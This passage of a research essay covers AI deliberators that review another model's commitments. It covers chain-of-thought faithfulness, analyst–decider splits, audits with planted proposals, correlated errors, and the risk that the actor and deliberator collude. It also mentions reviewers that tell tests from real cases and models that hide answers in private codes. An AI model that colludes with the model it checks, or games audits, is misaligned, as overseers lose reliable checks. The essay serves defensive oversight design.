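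The deliberator may also tailor its verdict to its audience. Instructions that mention the board is keen to close the deal reveal which verdict would please it. Designers can leave such remarks out, but they have to include the board's real requirements. If the deliberator writes its conditions first, as in the battery example, it also has less of a decision to justify.

### Careful reasoning from a bad starting point

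A deliberator could avoid every failure described so far and still approve a terrible commitment, because it may reason from a mistaken view. With a steel contract, market prices and delivery records can expose many such mistakes. They help much less with the commitments in Kokotajlo's argument, such as a policy of punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand. Whether such a policy is wise depends on disputed questions about bargaining and rational choice.

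DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the answers to questions of this kind help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and that no test can clearly show which answer is correct. Examples include which decision theory an agent should follow and how it should allow for possibilities it has not thought of. An AI could be excellent at everything with a checkable answer and still start with views on these questions that people would reject after reflection. People could leave the questions to wiser future AIs, but the views of the first AIs will shape those of their successors.

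DiGiovanni imagines two copies of a very capable AI discussing whether to cooperate with distant AIs they will never meet. One asks how likely those AIs are to make decisions the way the two copies do, and the other answers 0.213. When the first asks why it should trust the method behind that number, the other replies that the method has worked before. But they need a standard for what counts as working, and past success cannot justify that standard. They propose asking more copies of themselves, which restarts the regress. Honest effort cannot end it, because every copy starts with the same standards.

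DiGiovanni gives a simpler example about bargaining. Alice is worried about a costly conflict with Bob, so she commits to accept any offer above 20% of what they are dividing. Bob can now offer her 21%. She had not thought of a subtler policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If Bob demands 75 out of 100, for instance, she could accept with a probability slightly below two-thirds. Bob would then expect to get slightly less than 50, so he would do better to offer an even split. If the deliberator had not thought of this policy either, it could compare every option it knew, find that Alice's commitment is better than risking conflict, and approve it. Its verdict would depend on its reasoning, as the fourth premise requires, but Alice would still have given away much of her bargaining power.

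Decision theory can affect a verdict in a similar way. Suppose two companies use copies of the same model, and each copy must choose whether to keep an unenforceable agreement. Each company gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. *Causal decision theory* judges a choice by what it causes. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so the theory recommends breaking the agreement. *Functional decision theory* treats the choice as the output of a procedure that both copies run, so both will decide the same way. It therefore recommends keeping the agreement. Two deliberators could reason without error and still disagree about the agreement because they started from different theories.

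Current models are very good at working out what follows in such situations. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of 407 questions about agents that face copies or accurate predictions of themselves. Another 130 questions, which do not count towards models' scores, measure their attitudes, such as which theory they favour.

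Training can change those attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after researchers trained it by reward in games of this type against a copy of itself. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different developers, but each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials, so a deliberator from another developer would not necessarily start with a different view.

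### Judging without an answer key

If nobody can check the answers to such questions, a deliberator has to weigh the arguments about them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ratings of philosophical criticisms with human experts' ratings.

One item concerns the claim that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which says that all her beliefs are true, including those about what people ought to do.

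Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. The model assessed the objection under seven headings and noted that the premise describes a belief, but passed over the point that should have settled the matter. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Anyone who judged the review by its length and structure would have thought it thorough.

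They also compared ten pairs of models from 2025, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, generally by a small amount. They suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over. Newer models judge arguments better. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the wider index, 73.6, compared with an estimated practical maximum of about 91.

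A deliberator must also judge plans before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time on the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others had scores consistent with guessing.

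Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. It was the only one of five models to improve both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Longer deliberation can therefore improve this kind of judgement, but a company can't assume it will for the model it has chosen.

Baig and colleagues found two biases in models that would also hurt a deliberator. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. This weakens the hope that a narrow question will make review easier. A deliberator that knows the actor's task was to secure steel for three years may approve a bad contract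 because it completes that task.

The human standard is uncertain. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement reached 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A score of 60% therefore measures agreement with ten researchers, and some of the disagreements may not be the model's mistakes.

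The recorded discussions also help show what further deliberation can fix. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work, and in another 21% they gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. Disagreements like these can persist even after both people carefully reread the proposal.

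For commitments that depend on such views, designers could have the deliberator name the disputed assumptions behind its verdict and work out what it would decide under the main alternatives. If the verdict changes, the deliberator could defer to a person or ask for a commitment that the company can revise. Like Alice, it would still miss any alternative it had not thought of.

Leaving room for revision is also hard. DiGiovanni describes an AI that commits to do whatever a wiser version of itself would want, but defines "wiser" using its current method of assigning probabilities. If the AI later rejects that method, the commitment still binds the AI to it. A looser commitment would avoid this, but a rival who expects the AI to change its mind has less reason to give way.

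## Making the verdict depend on the reasoning, and testing that it does

The last premise of the argument for separation is that the verdict depends on the deliberator's reasoning. Asking the deliberator to think carefully is not enough to ensure this, but designers can split the deliberator in two. An *analyst* reads the documents and writes an analysis, and a *decider* reads only that analysis and returns the verdict.

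### A verdict from the analysis alone

Suppose the analyst has read the steel contract, the price forecasts and a rival's offer, and written two pages about them. The software passes those pages to the decider, which has seen nothing else about the case. If the analyst left out that the company cannot leave the contract for three years, the decider has no way to learn it.

Let *Q* be the case file, *R* the analysis and *V* the verdict. A single model first writes *R* with probability P(*R* | *Q*), then gives *V* with probability P(*V* | *Q*, *R*). Because it can still see *Q*, it can reach *V* from the file alone and ignore *R*. If a second model gives the verdict and sees only *R*, P(*V* | *R*) replaces P(*V* | *Q*, *R*). The analysis is then causally necessary, because the file can influence the verdict only through it.

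The decider also needs the list of possible verdicts and the company's standing policy, which reveal nothing about the particular contract. Showing it the file as well would weaken the design. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) gave small models common-sense questions along with another model's reasoning, which supported a different answer from the one they would have given unaided. The models adopted the supported answer 38% to 51% of the time when their initial belief was strong, and 57% to 83% of the time when it was weak. A decider that could see the contract might likewise give the verdict it would have given without the reasoning.

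The division controls how the analysis leads to the verdict, but not how the analyst arrives at the analysis. An analyst that leans towards signing after a first glance can write a case for signing. Wan and colleagues found signs of this in one model, Mistral-7B. The more certain it was before it reasoned, the shorter its explanations were, the fewer reasons they gave against the alternatives, and the more often they supported its original answer. With the steel contract, such an analyst might describe the price and the supplier's good record but not mention that the contract gives no right to leave. The decider could then weigh the analysis carefully and approve, and although its verdict would depend entirely on the analysis, the analyst's early leaning would have determined the outcome.

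The analyst might also write that the company should sign, and the decider might copy that verdict. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) passed reasoning from one model to another and found that the receiving model sometimes only extracted the stated answer, notably when it had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Designers can forbid the analyst from recommending a verdict and have code reject any analysis that contains one, but this check would miss an analysis that lists only the advantages of signing.

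### How the idea developed

The design comes from attempts to measure whether written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning, for example by adding mistakes or rewording it, and checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks.

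Many of the same researchers then looked for a remedy. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a method called factored decomposition:

1. The model breaks a question into subquestions. Asked whether one band formed before another, it asks when each band formed.
2. The model answers each subquestion in a new context, where it sees neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It uses the answers to revise the list of remaining subquestions, and continues until it has enough information.
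3. The model receives the original question together with the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. The table gives averages over 1,200 questions from four quiz datasets.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
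|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the answers more sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning, but only answering them in separate contexts gave better protection against the user's suggestion, because the model didn't see the suggestion there. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own.

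An analyst could use this method to find out how much steel the company will need in the third year, or what the contract charges for leaving early, without the actor's enthusiasm affecting the answers. The analyst could still leave out the most important subquestion. In the last step, the model sees the original question again, so it can ignore the answers it has collected.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured how far models use this shortcut. They took a question *Q*₀ with its reasoning *R*₀, and an altered question *Q*₁ with its own reasoning *R*₁. For example, *Q*₀ asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and *Q*₁ asks the same about Neptune. If *A* is a model's accuracy with a given question and reasoning, then

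indirect effect = *A*(*Q*₀, *R*₀) − *A*(*Q*₀, *R*₁)

direct effect = *A*(*Q*₀, *R*₀) − *A*(*Q*₁, *R*₀)

A large indirect effect means the answer depends on the reasoning, and a large direct effect means the question affects the answer without going through the reasoning. Across twelve models, results varied widely between tasks. On school mathematics, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 points and a direct effect of 1, while the stronger GPT-4 had 21 and 30. GPT-4 often identified the substituted steps as wrong and rightly ignored them, reaching the correct answer.

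Paul and colleagues also built a system called FRODO, which divides the work between two small models. They trained the first to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that was irrelevant or led to a wrong answer. They trained the second to give the answer the reasoning led to, even if it was wrong, and to score the right answer higher when it followed correct reasoning. In one comparison, FRODO raised the indirect effect from 32.2 to 39.9 points on one set of questions and from 29.2 to 31.2 on another. On each of four tasks, a model with 770 million parameters was about five points more accurate with FRODO than with ordinary training on written reasoning.

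FRODO's answering model still sees the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed it. (In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning.) Their training works as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of at most 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task.
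2. The software removes the question, and the model assigns a probability to the correct answer from the chain of thought alone.
3. A frozen copy of the untrained model does the same with its own chain of thought, *R*′. The reward is ln P(answer | *R*) − ln P′(answer | *R*′). If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.
4. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It also improves the model's ability to get the answer from them, and penalises text that the untrained model would have been unlikely to write.

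The last penalty discourages the model from hiding the answer in a private code. For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained another version that could see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
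| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

When the researchers damaged the reasoning, the version without the question lost more accuracy on every task except addition. The difference was 25 points on the science questions, 11 on the simpler word problems and about 5 on the other two. The reasoning also helped other models predict the answers. One of them was GPT-2, which is too weak to decipher a sophisticated private code. On addition, the untrained model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total, while the trained one added them one at a time.

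Removing the question lowered performance on general knowledge by 13 points. A decider may similarly go wrong when a case depends on details that the analyst thought too minor to include. Viteri and colleagues also acknowledge that their model could work out an answer while reading the question and compose the reasoning afterwards. They think the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely, but do not claim to have ruled it out.

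Their training needs questions with known answers, which strategic commitments mostly lack. A later result suggests that restricting what the answering step can see may matter more than the training. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines four tests of faithfulness into a score from 0 to 1. On easy science questions, an ordinary Llama model scored 0.165. Special training raised this to 0.217, while blocking the model's access to the question as it answered raised it to 0.627 without any training. FRODO's gains did not carry over to new datasets, where it averaged 0.365 and the untrained models averaged 0.366.

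The block in *CASE* keeps the answer from using the activations the model formed as it read the question, but the answer can still use those formed as the model wrote its reasoning with the question in view. Those activations can carry information that never appears in the text. When Wang and colleagues deleted the question and let the model answer from the reasoning text alone, it scored only 0.374 on the same questions, compared with 0.646 for the full method. A decider that is a separate model cannot use the analyst's activations at all. For a company that wants a readable record of everything behind a verdict, passing on only the text is the stricter choice, though it may perform worse.

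### Two writers on opposite sides

A one-sided analysis is less dangerous if another writer has to argue against it. Designers could have one writer argue for signing the steel contract and another argue against signing, then give both texts to the decider. The second writer would have a strong reason to mention that the contract lacks a right to leave.

Neither writer deliberates in this arrangement, because each one's conclusion is fixed before it starts. Liu and colleagues produced perfunctory reasoning on purpose in much the same way, by giving a model the answer and training it to write out the reasoning. This does less harm with two writers, because the decider makes the real choice when it compares their cases. The fourth premise therefore has to hold only for the decider.

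A rough calculation shows how adding a second writer could prevent more false approvals than improving the decider. Suppose a lone analyst omits the decisive objection in 30% of bad cases, and a writer who must argue against signing omits it in 10%. Suppose also that the decider always approves when the objection is missing and wrongly approves 5% of the time when it is present. The decider then approves 33.5% of bad cases with the lone analyst (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) and 14.5% with two writers (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). With the lone analyst, a decider that always refused when the objection was present would still approve 30%.

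This setup also causes more false rejections. A capable writer can find something wrong with any contract, and a decider that cannot see the file may not know how minor the fault is. When Xu's fact-checking models had to list the evidence on both sides, they similarly labelled more of the clear-cut claims as conflicting. The two writers may also contradict each other about a fact, such as whether a clause lets the company leave early. If each has to quote the passage it relies on, code can check that the quotation is in the contract, and the decider can read the wording.

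A single analyst that checks a contract against conditions written in advance uses less compute than two writers, and is probably enough when the conditions cover what matters. Two writers make more sense for an unusual commitment, where nobody can list the important conditions beforehand. The works above test only single writers, so a company should try both designs on the same cases. In either design, the decider will not learn of a decisive fact that no writer notices.

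### Five tests of a deliberator

A company cannot tell from the design alone whether its deliberator works. Probes and forced answering can help with an open-weight model, but many companies use models whose activations they cannot read. An audit can instead rely on inputs and verdicts:

1. Add proposals that the auditors know to be good or bad to the queue, and measure both error rates.
2. Compare the verdicts with those the model gives without deliberating.
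3. Change one decisive fact and see whether the verdict follows.
4. Replace the analysis with one from another case.
5. Repeat the runs to separate real changes from random variation.

**Planted proposals** test whether the deliberator makes good decisions. Auditors can take real past contracts and spoil some of them, for instance by deleting the right to leave or raising the minimum purchase. The gate needs a secret list of these contracts so that it never signs one. Auditors need to measure false rejections as well as false approvals, because a deliberator that rejects everything has no false approvals. The results can overstate how well the deliberator performs if the planted faults are obvious, and they don't cover kinds of fault the auditors didn't think of.

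**Removing the deliberation** shows whether it changes any verdicts. The auditors give a model the same file and have it answer immediately. If they can see the model's probabilities, they can also use the "necessity" score of Liu and colleagues. Let *p* be the probability of the original answer with reasoning and *p*₀ its probability without. Then

necessity = (ln *p* − ln *p*₀) / −(ln *p* + ln *p*₀)

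A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, and a score near 1 means it needed the reasoning. The score can mislead when both probabilities are high. If *p* is 0.99 and *p*₀ is 0.98, the score is 0.34, even though the reasoning made almost no practical difference.

Comparing an immediate verdict with one reached after deliberation can't by itself show whether the deliberation was perfunctory or whether it helped. If the verdicts match, the deliberation may have confirmed a right answer, and if they differ, it may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues add that a model trained always to reason may do badly without reasoning just because the situation is unfamiliar.

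**Changing a fact** shows whether the deliberator responds to what matters. The auditors might add a right to leave the steel contract after one year, keep everything else the same, and work out beforehand which verdict should result. They should also change something irrelevant, such as the supplier's name, which should not affect the verdict. With a single model, the verdict may change correctly and still come from a snap judgement. Splitting the deliberator into an analyst and a decider makes the result easier to interpret. If the analysis leaves out the new clause, the error is in the analyst. If the analysis includes the clause but the verdict is still wrong, the error is in the decider.

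Auditors can also edit the reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) does this with a puzzle in which a model tracks four letters as they swap places among four boxes. The researchers change the arrangement at one step and let the model continue, so they can calculate the answer it should reach if it follows the altered step. Larger models followed their steps more, the opposite of the trend Lanham and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, because a large model can answer many quiz questions without its reasoning but can hardly guess where the letters end up after 24 swaps. Either way, a deliberator's model size is a poor guide to how closely it follows its analysis.

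Edits like these can make reasoning look less important than it is, as Macar and colleagues found when they inserted objections from outside. They also found that a model may restore a planning statement after a tester deletes it, and that these statements had large effects when they stayed deleted. An edit near the end of the reasoning may also do nothing, even if the earlier reasoning was decisive. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which reasoning steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through.

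**Swapping the analysis** shows whether its content matters or only its presence. Liu and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task, such as calendar dates in place of strings of ones and zeros. If the model was still about as likely to give its original answer, the content had not mattered. The test identified models that they had trained to write irrelevant reasoning before a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example of this behaviour. In one problem, each shark had as many of one kind of bone as each bass had of another, which was 11. The model reasoned about canned peas and chicken wings, arrived at 0, and then correctly answered 11.

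That problem needs hardly any reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that the content of the reasoning becomes indispensable on what it calls maximally serial tasks, which require a long series of dependent steps. If someone replaces the reasoning with unrelated text, no standard transformer language model can keep its accuracy, however it was trained. A deliberator could therefore pass a swap test on long calculations and still judge contracts by first impressions.

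In the divided design, the decider should follow the swapped analysis, because it cannot detect that the text belongs to another contract. If it still gives the original verdict, it may be approving by default, or some detail such as a file name may be revealing which contract is under review. In daily use, being unable to detect a swap would be dangerous, because a mix-up between two files could get the wrong contract signed. The gate should therefore check that the analysis, as well as the approval, matches the current draft.

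A decider that follows any text it receives will score perfectly on the swap test and on edits to the analysis, but it will also approve a ruinous contract if the analyst praises it. FRODO's training encourages this behavior by teaching the answering model to give wrong answers after wrong reasoning. The verdict then depends on the reasoning, as the fourth premise requires, but it will be unsound if the reasoning is. Testing whether the whole arrangement reaches good verdicts requires the planted proposals.

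Repeated runs show how much of any change in the verdict is due to chance. A model can return different verdicts on the same file because it picks its words partly at random. If it approves a contract 90% of the time, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An auditor who ran the original and edited versions once each could easily mistake that disagreement for an effect of the edit.

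If an edit lowers the true approval rate from 90% to 60%, five runs of each version give a standard error of about 26 percentage points for the difference, nearly as large as the effect. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 13 points, less than half the effect, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from chance. Repetition cannot detect a consistent mistake, however, so a deliberator that misreads the penalty clause the same way every time will look reliable.

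### A worked audit

Suppose auditors plant 300 bad proposals and 300 good ones. They record the verdict on each before and after deliberation, counting "amend" and "defer" as rejections.

| Immediate verdict, then verdict after deliberation | 300 bad proposals | 300 good proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, then approve | 9 | 246 |
| Approve, then reject | 33 (corrected) | 18 (new errors) |
| Reject, then approve | 6 (new errors) | 24 (corrected) |
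| Reject, then reject | 252 | 12 |

Deliberation changed 81 of the 600 verdicts, correcting 57 errors and introducing 24. False approvals fell from 42 (14%) to 15 (5%), and false rejections fell from 36 (12%) to 30 (10%).

If deliberation had no effect on the error rate, corrections and new errors would be about equally common. Among the bad proposals, there were 33 corrections and 6 new errors. A fair coin tossed 39 times would give a split at least that uneven only about once in 70,000 attempts. Among the good proposals, there were 24 corrections and 18 new errors, and 42 tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. The auditors can conclude that deliberation helps the model reject bad contracts, but the results don't establish that it helps the model approve good ones.

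The six new false approvals are worth reading closely because deliberation changed a correct rejection to an approval in each. The company could prevent them by requiring both verdicts to be approvals. Nine bad proposals (3%) would then get through, but the gate would block 54 good ones (18%). If one real proposal in ten is bad, this rule would stop two more bad contracts in every 1,000 proposals and block 72 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad contract does more harm than 36 needless rejections.

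Suppose the designers now improve the deliberator, and it approves none of a fresh set of 300 bad proposals. The set has to be fresh because they used the old one to make the improvements. If the true rate of false approvals were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the auditors can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean ten signed contracts for every 1,000 bad proposals. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 bad proposals with no false approvals. The proposals also have to be separate cases, since 300 variations on ten contracts provide much less information than 300 different contracts.

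The results hold only for the model version the auditors tested. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. An updated deliberator might therefore do as well as before on the planted proposals while relying less on its analysis, so auditors need to repeat all five tests after an update.

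The calculation also assumes that the deliberator treats planted proposals like real ones. A model may recognise a planted case from an invented company name, suspiciously round figures or a fault that is too neat, and examine it more carefully than usual. Auditors can test this by asking another capable model to sort a mixture of planted and real proposals. If it does clearly better than chance, the deliberator may also be able to tell them apart, and the auditors should make the planted ones more realistic. Failure to sort them is weaker evidence, because the deliberator might notice something that the other model missed. Auditors should therefore also check whether the real contracts that the deliberator approved turn out badly more often than its results on the planted cases would suggest.

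## Shared errors and collusion

An audit with planted proposals measures how often the deliberator approves contracts that the auditors have made bad on purpose. The bad contracts it reviews in daily use are different because the actor, also a language model, has already misjudged them as good, and the deliberator may make the same mistake.

### Four ways to fail together

Suppose the steel contract ties the price to a market index that the supplier can push up by reporting its own sales. The actor proposes the contract and the deliberator approves it. This could happen in four ways:

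- Neither model realises that the supplier can influence the index, so they share a blind spot.
- The deliberator is too generous because the contract reads like something it would have written itself.
- The deliberator notices the problem, but the actor's argument persuades it that the index is harmless.
- The deliberator recognises that the clause is bad and approves the contract anyway, because the two models are coordinating against the company.

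Only the last of these is collusion. Auditors can look for each cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | A change that should correct the verdict | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Using a reviewer with different knowledge | A deliberator that makes different mistakes, or outside facts |
| Familiar-looking output | Rewriting the same terms in another style | One standard form for all proposals |
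| Persuasion | Removing the actor's argument | Withholding the argument until the deliberator has recorded its findings |
| Collusion | Sending the same text from an unrelated actor | Separate rewards, restricted messages and changing partners |

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Blocking private messages won't help a deliberator that doesn't understand the index, and a model from another developer may be just as easy to persuade.

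Some evidence suggests that models favour familiar-looking output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the exam answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. But a judge without a key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. Part of the apparent favouritism may therefore come from shared errors rather than a preference for similar output.

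Models' preference for their own answers also looks smaller than it once did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and found that the judges' uncertainty explained, on average, 89.6% of the measured preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will sometimes choose its own by chance. Some bias remained after correcting for this.

There is stronger evidence that models can be persuaded. All 14 models tested as judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) were susceptible to persuasive wording and often gave inflated marks to wrong solutions. But a deliberator should still be open to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as legal decision-makers, found that smaller models were sometimes hard to persuade because they had trouble weighing the arguments.

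### What correlation does to a second check

If the actor proposes a bad commitment with probability *p*, and the deliberator independently makes the same misjudgement with probability *q*, both errors happen with probability *pq*. When *p* and *q* are both 10%, a bad commitment passes the gate in 1% of cases.

If the two models tend to err on the same cases, the figure is higher. The correlation between two yes-or-no events, written φ, is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together. The probability that both models err is

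*pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the actor and the deliberator each err in 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. In 1,000 cases, the actor makes 100 bad proposals, and the deliberator stops 45 of them. An independent deliberator with the same error rate would stop 90.

Accuracy can make up for similarity. Both models cannot err more often than either does alone, so a deliberator that errs in 2% of cases lets through at most 2%, however closely its errors follow the actor's. An independent deliberator could err in 20% of cases and let through the same share. (When the two error rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. For rates of 10% and 2%, its maximum is about 0.43.)

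### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

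That figure shows how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it can't be used in the formula. Goel and colleagues started from a measure that is closer to φ. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the actor and deliberator are both right or both wrong in 91% of cases, compared with 82% by chance. The score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is also 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities. They applied it to 130 models and compared each only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain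 this.

Three studies measured φ itself among models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each correlation, with both error rates set at 10%.

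| Models compared | Average correlation of errors | Bad commitments let through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Models from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Models from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
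| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The three leading models in the last row come from three developers, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. They were right about 92% of the time, so the estimate is based on roughly 30 errors per model, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

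The studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost none among the leading models, whose errors were about as correlated across developers as within Google's Gemini family. Tests on working agents suggest that changing the model matters more than changing the company. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that agents failed together more often when they ran on the same model, but choosing the second model from another company brought no reliable further gain. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites related work in which two instances of one model handed work to each other, and both failed on 90% of the missions where either did.

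A small model may be a poor deliberator for a leading one, despite the low correlation of 0.07. The small models in that study were wrong about a third of the time. With that error rate, the formula gives 4.4% instead of 1.6%, and the deliberator would probably also block many good contracts. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a much weaker checker misses more of them even if its own mistakes are unrelated.

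Small models may be more useful as extra members of a panel. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. For Kohli's nine judges this is about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim raised the figure from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small models to six leading ones, and the panel's majority vote became slightly more accurate, at 91.5% instead of 90%. A panel of just the three leading models in the table reached 93.3%, so the most varied panel was not the most accurate one.

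None of these studies paired an actor with a deliberator or used contracts. A company can estimate the correlation between its own two models' errors by having both judge the same 500 past proposals. If each is wrong on 50, they would share about five errors if their errors were independent, and 27 or 28 if the correlation were 0.5. The proposals should include the unusual ones the company worries about most, because the average can be low even when both models fail on a particular group of cases.

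The gate can also share the actor's blind spot if a model wrote the gate's code. As *Bounded Loops* points out, a model that overlooks a case in its own work may also write checks that miss it. For instance, if the actor's model wrote the rule that compares prices, the rule may leave out contracts priced by an index. The company should record which model wrote each check and have a person or a different model test the most important ones.

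### When a side deal pays

For decades, economists have studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper on the model he published in 1986, describes an organisation with three levels. A *principal* wants good work, an *agent* does the work, and a *supervisor* reports on it because the principal cannot observe it directly.

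In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the two cannot make side deals, the factory owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can safely tie the worker's pay to the reports.

The fixed wage stops working once hidden payments are possible. Suppose a reported fault costs the worker $100. The worker can offer the engineer $50 to hide it, and both are $50 better off than if the engineer had told the truth. The engineer's reports then contain no information, and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than money.

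The owner can prevent the deal by outbidding the worker. The worker would pay at most $100 for the engineer's silence, so a $100 bonus for each fault the engineer proves would make silence unprofitable. If the worker has to pay in favours, and $100 spent on them is worth only $60 to the engineer, a $60 bonus is enough. This works only if the engineer cannot invent faults. Similarly, developers could reward a deliberator for each correct rejection, but rewarding every rejection would teach it to reject everything.

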